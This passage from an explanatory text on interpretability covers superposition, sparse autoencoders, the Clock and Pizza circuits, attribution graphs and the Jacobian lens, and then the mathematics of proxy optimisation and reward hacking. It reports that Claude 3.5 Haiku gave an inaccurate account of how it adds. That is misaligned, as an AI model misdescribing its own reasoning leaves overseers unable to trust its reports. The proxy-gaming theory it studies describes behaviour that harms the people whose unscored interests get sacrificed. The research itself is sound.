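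A network must also compute with the features it stores, for example to work out whether a text is both a question and about dogs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes representational superposition, which compresses features, from computational superposition, where a layer computes with more features than it has neurons. The limits on computing with features are much tighter than the limits on storing them. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons that is roughly ten million, ignoring a constant factor, while the storage formula above gives about 70 billion.

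Networks can still compute in superposition within those limits. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a layer that detects whether both features in a pair are present, for more pairs than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values in superposition. But the geometry of nearly perpendicular directions, which people often cite to explain how much a network can hold, is little help in estimating how much it can compute.

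### Other reasons for mixed neurons

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample with two features at right angles and two neurons. If we rotate the features by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features still don't overlap, and rotating back separates them perfectly. Similarly, if a network multiplied x by y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, its neurons would respond to sums and differences, so a researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron reacts to both. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions, which must overlap, rather than by what neurons respond to. A single decoder must also be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

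Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that noise in the neurons, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can cause polysemanticity even when a network has more neurons than it needs.

Another possibility is a compositional code, which Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) distinguishes from superposition using coloured shapes. If one neuron responds to red and another to triangles, the red neuron is active for red circles, red squares and red triangles. It seems to have several meanings only to someone looking for a neuron for each kind of object. A network might also represent some features nonlinearly. For instance, a short activation vector might mean one thing and a longer one in the same direction another. No list of directions would then describe those features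 correctly. Elhage and colleagues expect nonlinear codes to be inefficient for neural networks in general but don't rule them out.

In a language model, a neuron that responds to both river banks and lenders might represent two meanings, or it might just respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on polysemantic neurons overlooked this ambiguity, and that shared word forms distort the usual measures of superposition.

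None of this makes superposition unlikely. The car neuron in InceptionV1 is hard to explain by a rotation alone, since the network had a clean car signal and then spread it over dog detectors. But for large language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid and was wrong but useful for a time.

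### Tests in language models

Researchers can test for superposition in the output layer of a language model, which contains a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated the tokens as features and examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that all four are strongly in superposition. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as their version of the toy model predicts.

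This is weaker evidence than it seems, because more than 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlapping, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Their second prediction is a stricter test. In the toy model with strong superposition, the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m to the power −0.91, with an error of 0.04. That is close, but wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of width and depth. The test also doesn't directly measure concepts in the middle layers, because nobody has a list of those concepts like the list of tokens that a model's designers choose.

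### Whether "feature" names a real unit

The lack of such a list raises the more basic question of what a feature is. In the toy model, the researchers decided what the features were. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions. Under the one they had in mind as they wrote, a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition makes sense of superposition, but it is hard to apply because it defines one network's features by what a larger network would do, and nobody may have trained that larger network. They were not firmly committed to it and warned against settling on a definition too early.

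Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Two dictionaries for the same network can differ just because their training started from different random values, and a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the method creates these features instead of finding them.

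Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a different explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that there is a fixed set of "atomic" features, that each activation vector is a weighted sum of their directions, and that only a few are active for any input. They prove that, under some further conditions, a small dictionary recovers the most common atomic features, and larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should therefore share many features.

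The test used two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Two directions counted as a match if they were within 45 degrees of each other, which almost never happens with unrelated random directions in three or four thousand dimensions. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Between dictionaries trained on different texts, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that picks the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent.

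These results make it hard to claim that the dictionaries are arbitrary. They don't establish that atoms exist, since a substantial share of the directions had no match, and models that generate text may differ from embedding models. It is also unclear whether some features are mixtures. One feature in the 4,096 dictionary is active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues treat it as a mixture because the largest dictionary has separate features for these meanings, but it could also be a valid feature for a family of similar words.

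Researchers can't tell from a dictionary's stability which description is right for the network itself. Shi and colleagues distinguish between recovering a feature's direction and showing that the network uses it. To show that the network uses it, researchers need to change the feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

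## What reverse engineering has recovered from trained networks

Such tests are most convincing when researchers can describe a network's whole mechanism before changing its parts. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a small network that adds two whole numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. It has one attention layer, which carries information between token positions, and one layer of 512 neurons, which processes each position separately.

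Nothing in the input marks the symbols as numbers. Each of the 113 possible inputs is a separate token with its own list of 128 weights, which start out random. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually gave the right remainder for nearly all the other pairs, so it had not just memorised the answers.

### Addition on a circle

The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus four hours is two o'clock because the hand starts again after twelve. The network assigns each number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each number lies k places further around the circle than the one before, so the numbers are in order when k = 1, and consecutive numbers are fourteen places apart when k = 14.

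The weights for the two input tokens supply the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention layer and the neurons then combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights turn these two values into a score for each possible answer c, equal to cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score for 100 + 50 therefore peaks at c = 37, because 150 − 37 = 113.

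With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, because all the waves peak there, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. They then found that the output weights respond to just ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. A formula built from those ten waves matches the output weights with an error below 0.55 per cent. Most individual neurons also follow a simple formula with a single frequency. The strongest evidence comes from changing the network and measuring its loss again:

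| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the summed-angle terms in those formulas | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing everything except those directions slightly improves its performance, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. The hardness results of Barceló and colleagues don't prevent this analysis, because a computer can quickly check all 12,769 inputs.

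The explanation also makes the network's training less opaque. The network had memorised its examples after about 1,400 rounds of training. Over the next 8,000 rounds it gradually developed the circular method, but this did not show in its results on unseen pairs, which stayed poor. Those results improved suddenly only once a penalty on large weights had removed most of the memorised answers.

### A second algorithm for the same task

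Similar networks do not always learn this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Some networks used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock, while others used a previously undescribed one, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 o'clock, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

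This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The scores for a single circle show the weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of a circle. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of answers right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4 per cent with three.

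The same factor let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. When they isolated single circles in a network without a working attention mechanism, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. The Clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to make from ReLUs because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). As the researchers increased the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher strengths.

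Training had produced two correct methods that nobody specified, and which one it produced depended on settings that engineers normally choose for other reasons. Many networks may use neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that answered perfectly passed a strict test for arranging their numbers in circles, and in deeper transformers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these to later work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract description that would cover the different solutions.

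An algorithm can also look unreadable because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of networks that multiply and return a remainder found a mixture of all frequencies, which seemed harder to interpret than the method for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mixture appears only because those studies arranged the numbers in their usual order. If we list them as powers of a suitable number instead, multiplication becomes addition of exponents. For example, when we divide by 7 and keep the remainder, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷. The powers of 3 repeat after six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, which matches the remainder of 3 when 24 is divided by 7. When researchers list the numbers this way, they find a few clean frequencies, as they do for addition.

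### Maps of the input

Researchers were trying to extract the methods of trained networks before the transformer existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that in 1992 Giles and colleagues described the hidden states of a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence one symbol at a time, as the states of a simple machine with fixed rules for moving between them. For larger networks, many researchers settled for attribution maps, which give each part of an input, such as a pixel, a share of the credit for the output. These maps are usually shown as a heat map over the picture.

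Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change drastically. Some did, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, still produced much the same map after the upper layers had been randomised. Its maps mostly traced the edges in the photograph, which makes them look convincing whether or not the network uses those edges.

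Several widely used methods explain an output by taking its difference from the output for some baseline, such as a black image, and dividing all of that difference among the input's features. The tent function from the chapter on depth shows why this can mislead. It returns ½ at both x = ¼ and x = ¾, so with a baseline of zero, x gets a share of ½ in both cases. But raising x slightly raises the output at ¼ and lowers it at ¾. In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit. For reasonably flexible models, if a method of this kind also treats sums of models consistently, a user relying on its results alone can do no better than random guessing about how the output responds to a change in the input.

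### How to train a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who want the intermediate steps have to look inside, where superposition means that single neurons are poor units. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to supply better ones. To train one, they first run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one layer for every token. The autoencoder turns each x into a much longer list f, the feature activations, and then rebuilds x from that list:

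f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x′ = Df + d

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the researchers keep its length fixed. Gradient descent adjusts A, b, D and d to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part of the loss penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises feature activity, so training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few features. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature.

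This loss is also a proxy. Nobody can directly measure whether the language model uses a feature, so the loss favours accurate copies and short lists of features instead. The penalty causes some predictable errors. If a single feature has strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder outputs 0.9. In the pentagon of the previous chapter, features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, add up to the same vector as feature 2 at strength 0.618. When features 1 and 3 are present, the penalty is 2λ for the true description and 0.618λ for the false one, so the autoencoder outputs feature 2.

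### How to build an attribution graph

An autoencoder describes one layer's activations but not what the next layer does with them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore train a transcoder, which predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input. In their version, each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss again combines errors and activity, but the penalty on activity levels off, so a strongly active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features.

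The features can take over from all the model's neurons at once. In an 18-layer test model, the result predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Since that leaves a large gap, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate, corrected copy for each prompt they want to explain:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and its attention patterns, which determine how much each position receives from each of the others.
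2. They run the transcoder, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output.
3. They draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. The arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
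4. They delete the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, since there may still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

The exact match in step 2 is not evidence that the graph is correct, because the error terms guarantee the match. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

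*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that answer, although the graph also contains such a link.

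### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate the sum as "about 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table to find that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing one group of features at a time. When they reversed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the feature for "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph correctly identifies the features that determine the last digit, but it doesn't fully predict the model's answer when they are reversed.

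Lindsey and colleagues first found the 6-and-9 feature in plain sums, but it is also active in astronomical tables where the next time to be filled in should end in 5, and in references to scientific journals. For example, volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same feature for addition in different contexts.

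They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens, rather than the method in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic because correct answers lowered the loss. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the computation, so a model can fluently describe a correct method that it did not use.

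Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure based on their own judgement. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. In the other cases, the important steps may lie in the error terms or the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for sharing such analyses.

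### A test against a simpler method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published much less encouraging results in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages missing from the training examples. Their baseline was a linear probe, a single weighted sum of a layer's activations fitted to examples that people had labelled harmful or harmless. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of messages. Detectors built from a few sparse autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on the new ones. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

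This doesn't contradict the work on Haiku, because the tasks are different. A probe can only find what researchers have already thought of and can label. Nobody would have trained a probe for "about 92" without first suspecting that the model adds by rough size. Lindsey and colleagues expect simple tools such as probes to be enough for testing many hypotheses once someone has thought of them, and they value the graphs for suggesting new ones.

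Still, the result counts against a stronger claim that people sometimes make, that sparse autoencoder features are the units the model itself works in. If they were, a few features should have captured harmful intent about as well as a weighted sum of everything. The dictionary may have lacked the right feature or split it into many narrow ones. Either would be a serious problem for someone who searches a dictionary for signs of danger and finds none.

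### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a network can't easily spread a concept across many neurons.

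They then chose 20 simple tasks and removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the loss on each task below a set limit. They removed a part by freezing it at its average activation. The circuits that remained in the sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, because the model did badly on a task when the researchers removed only the circuit for it.

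One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is active for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. More text without brackets lowers the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause the model to make errors, which proved correct. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Studying the circuit revealed this fault, which the original test examples had not.

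At a given size, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and performance, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Mistral Large 4 has more than ten thousand times as many. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think it unlikely that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. Interpreting each of their three circuits by hand also took a researcher about a day.

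They have therefore begun training sparse models as translations of existing dense ones, using extra networks to convert activations between the two at every layer. The results so far are preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it tested.

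### Reading activations as words

Anthropic's more recent method works on its large commercial models and needs no dictionary of learned features. Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they calculate how a slight change in the activations would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

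J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

J is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian, and the method is called the Jacobian lens. Multiplying an activation vector by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that this vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. The method averages over texts because a calculation for a single text would mix this general tendency with the vector's effects specific to that text.

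In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but in its middle layers the lens showed words about introspection, along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed such word-like directions, the model could still write fluently and parse its input but had difficulty with more complex reasoning.

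Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model has a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, and does much more processing that it can't report. This would fit Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds. They compare the small set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information in the brain available for speech and deliberate thought, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

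The lens only covers concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also lists concepts without explaining how the model gets from one to the next, which an attribution graph at least attempts to do. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can try the method.

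### Whether an explanation is unique

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

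They also tested whole algorithms. They took the internal value that was supposed to represent one step of the algorithm, copied it from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Several incompatible algorithms got a perfect score. A single algorithm could also match several different parts of the network's activations equally well.

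A modified XOR network shows how rival circuits can arise. Suppose it contains two complete copies of the textbook formula, adds their outputs, and answers "yes" if the total is above one half. Either copy gives every right answer alone, so two circuits with no neurons in common both pass. Both would fail Gao and colleagues' second test, because removing one copy leaves the answers unchanged, so neither is necessary. Méloux and colleagues likewise point to a framework that requires several complementary tests. Extra tests reduce the number of candidates but don't guarantee that only one remains.

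In larger networks, the circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they choose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that a circuit can change substantially when researchers swap the examples of a concept for equivalent ones or paraphrase the prompts. Other explanations work on the examples used to find them but fail on new ones. These failures are more worrying than the two XOR copies because the explanation is wrong about inputs that people care about.

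One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Engineers often have several descriptions of the same machine and choose the one that answers their question. Researchers used the bracket circuit to correctly predict a failure on long lists, and a rival circuit that led to the same prediction would have been just as useful. When two explanations lead to different predictions, researchers can look for an input or an internal change that separates them. Zhong and colleagues did this with the Clock and the Pizza, which give the same answers but different scores for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

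This seems right, but it means that an explanation's value depends on the question. The engineers with the neural pump controller don't need a single true account of its weights. They need to know whether it will ever run the pump below 1,200 revolutions per minute, and any circuit that predicts this correctly is enough. But a circuit found and tested only on daytime readings may match the controller perfectly during the day and still mispredict what it does on a quiet night.

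## What happens to the variables a criterion leaves out

The pump's criterion was energy per litre, with no term for the bearing, and the best speed left the bearing without enough cooling water. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this problem in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

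Variables usually compete for something limited, such as money, time, space or attention. Suppose a computer draws up a school timetable of 25 hours a week, and its criterion is the expected test results in mathematics and reading. Any hour of music could become an hour of mathematics, which would raise the expected results at least slightly. The best timetable by this criterion therefore has no music, although the criterion contains nothing against music.

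### A model of an incomplete criterion

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and people care about all of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- True utility, U, is the value of a state to people. It is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
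- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. More of anything therefore uses up some of a shared budget.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The optimiser works on a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of them.
- The optimiser changes the state gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. It may take any route.

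If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there (their Theorem 1). To prove this, suppose that some omitted attribute is still above its bound in the final state. Lowering it slightly reduces C and frees some of the budget. Since C is continuous, we can use the freed budget to raise a scored attribute slightly and still have a feasible state. The proxy rises with the scored attribute and does not depend on the omitted one, so the new state scores higher, which contradicts the assumption that the optimiser had finished.

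Theorem 1 doesn't imply that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a final state may be optimal, since the gains in the scored attributes could outweigh the losses in the others.

### Four attributes and one budget

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose A + B as the proxy.

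Suppose the service starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, which uses the whole budget, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the optimiser raises A and B together and lowers C and D together, this happens:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
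| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy also raises utility. Because the budget is a sum of squares, a small increase in an attribute uses more of the budget when the attribute is already large. At the start, giving up a small amount of C allows a gain in A seven times as large. When all four attributes equal 5, the exchange is one for one and utility is at its maximum of 20. By the time A is 7 and C is 1, the same reduction in C allows a gain in A only a seventh as large. The exchange still raises the proxy, so the optimiser continues. Gaining the last 1 per cent of the proxy's value removes all remaining diversity and well-being and lowers utility from 16 to 14.1.

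The pump follows a similar pattern. Slowing it from 1,500 to 1,200 revolutions per minute cuts its energy use from 358 to 311 joules per litre and leaves the bearing safe. Slowing it the rest of the way, to 1,000, saves only 11 more joules per litre and destroys the bearing.

The service loses fairly little because C and D stop at zero, and A and B are still worth 14.1 when they do. Letting them go negative would not change this. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing C below zero would use budget instead of freeing it.

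### When the loss has no limit

A different budget removes that protection. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) considers two attributes, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone and y can't fall below zero, the optimiser ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0.

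Here, however, 2ʸ keeps shrinking as y becomes more negative, so lowering y always frees a little more of the budget. If the lower bound on y is −10, the optimiser ends with x at 4.32 and a utility of −5.7. If the bound is −100, utility falls to −95.7, because the optimiser has given up a hundred units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 describes when losses can grow like this. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the budget, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact, which here means closed and bounded. This means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the budget or is worse than the chosen level. Under this condition, for any utility level, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes utility to that level or below,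 as long as the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof again exchanges an omitted attribute for a scored one. Compactness guarantees that one of the states with utility at least u has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound leaves enough room, we can lower an omitted attribute in that state and raise a scored one, which gives a higher score. The optimiser therefore ends with a higher score than any state with utility at least u, so its final state must have utility below u.

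The theorem also holds in reverse, so if the condition fails, utility does not fall in this way for at least one incomplete proxy and one route the optimiser could take. Neth gives an example with a budget of x + y ≤ 5, a true utility of x + 2y and y as the proxy. Each unit of x that the optimiser gives up makes room in the budget for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so people should want it to keep driving x down for ever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition tends to hold in the more familiar situation where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility, or uses more of the budget, the more of that attribute there already is.

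### When omitted variables stay moderate

Russell wrote that an optimiser will "often" set omitted variables to extreme values. The search pushes an omitted variable towards an extreme only if that variable is connected to the scored ones. The colour of the pump house, for example, has no effect on energy per litre, so the search does not push it either way. The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell excludes such unconnected variables by assuming that every attribute draws on the same budget.

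The pressure on omitted variables also seems to disappear if the criterion is a modest target instead of "as much as possible". Imagine a heating system that loses points according to the squared difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. An ordinary thermostat can keep the average at 20 without taking much from anything else. But people open doors and the weather changes, so the temperature varies. The expected penalty is:

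(average temperature − 20)² + variance of the temperature

Once the average temperature is right, an optimiser can still improve the score by reducing the variance, which measures how widely the temperature fluctuates. It might run a heater and a cooler at the same time, so that either can respond at once, or keep the doors locked. Even with an ordinary target of 20 degrees, the optimiser can use unlimited energy to get closer to a room that never departs from it. Giving full marks for anything between 19 and 21 degrees weakens this incentive, but the optimiser can still gain by further reducing the chance that the temperature leaves that range.

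An omitted variable can also cause harm without reaching an extreme. The flow of water past the pump's bearing fell by only a third, but that was enough to ruin the bearing. The flow fell no further because below 1,000 revolutions per minute, the standing consumption per litre outweighs the saving in drag. Russell's claim explains why omitted variables tend to move in the wrong direction, but how far they can safely move depends on the system.

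### Whether people end up worse off than before

Neth's main objection to Theorem 2 is that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak. It shows only that optimisation would do harm if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. In his example with a lower bound of zero, compactness holds for both starting points he considers, but utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when optimisation starts from x = y = 3 and rises from 4 to 4.25 when it starts from x = y = 2.

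He also considers it too strong, because it rules out every utility function that can't fall below some level. Every feasible state is at least as good as that level, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once we ignore the lower bounds. For example, replacing x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1 doesn't change the ranking of states, and the optimiser ends in the same bad corner, but the condition no longer holds.

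This criticism seems correct, and Neth offers a more useful condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the current one. By Theorem 1, the optimiser ends in such a state, so people end up worse off than if they had done nothing. For example, a university department might score itself on the number of papers it publishes and leave out how significant they are. If no number of insignificant papers would be as good as what the department produces now, maximising the count will eventually do harm. Someone who knows the department can judge whether this condition holds without understanding compact sets.

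In the recommendation example, this condition holds if the service starts at a utility of 20 but not if it starts at 16, because a state with no diversity can reach 17.3 if the other three attributes share the budget equally. A service that starts at 16 still ends up worse off, because the optimiser removes well-being as well as diversity. Actual Balance therefore guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. Like the two theorems, it covers only where the process ends, not how soon utility starts to fall.

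Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare criteria without referring to a starting point. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the true reward and J₂ is the proxy, then switching from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The pair of reward functions is unhackable if no such switch exists between any two policies.

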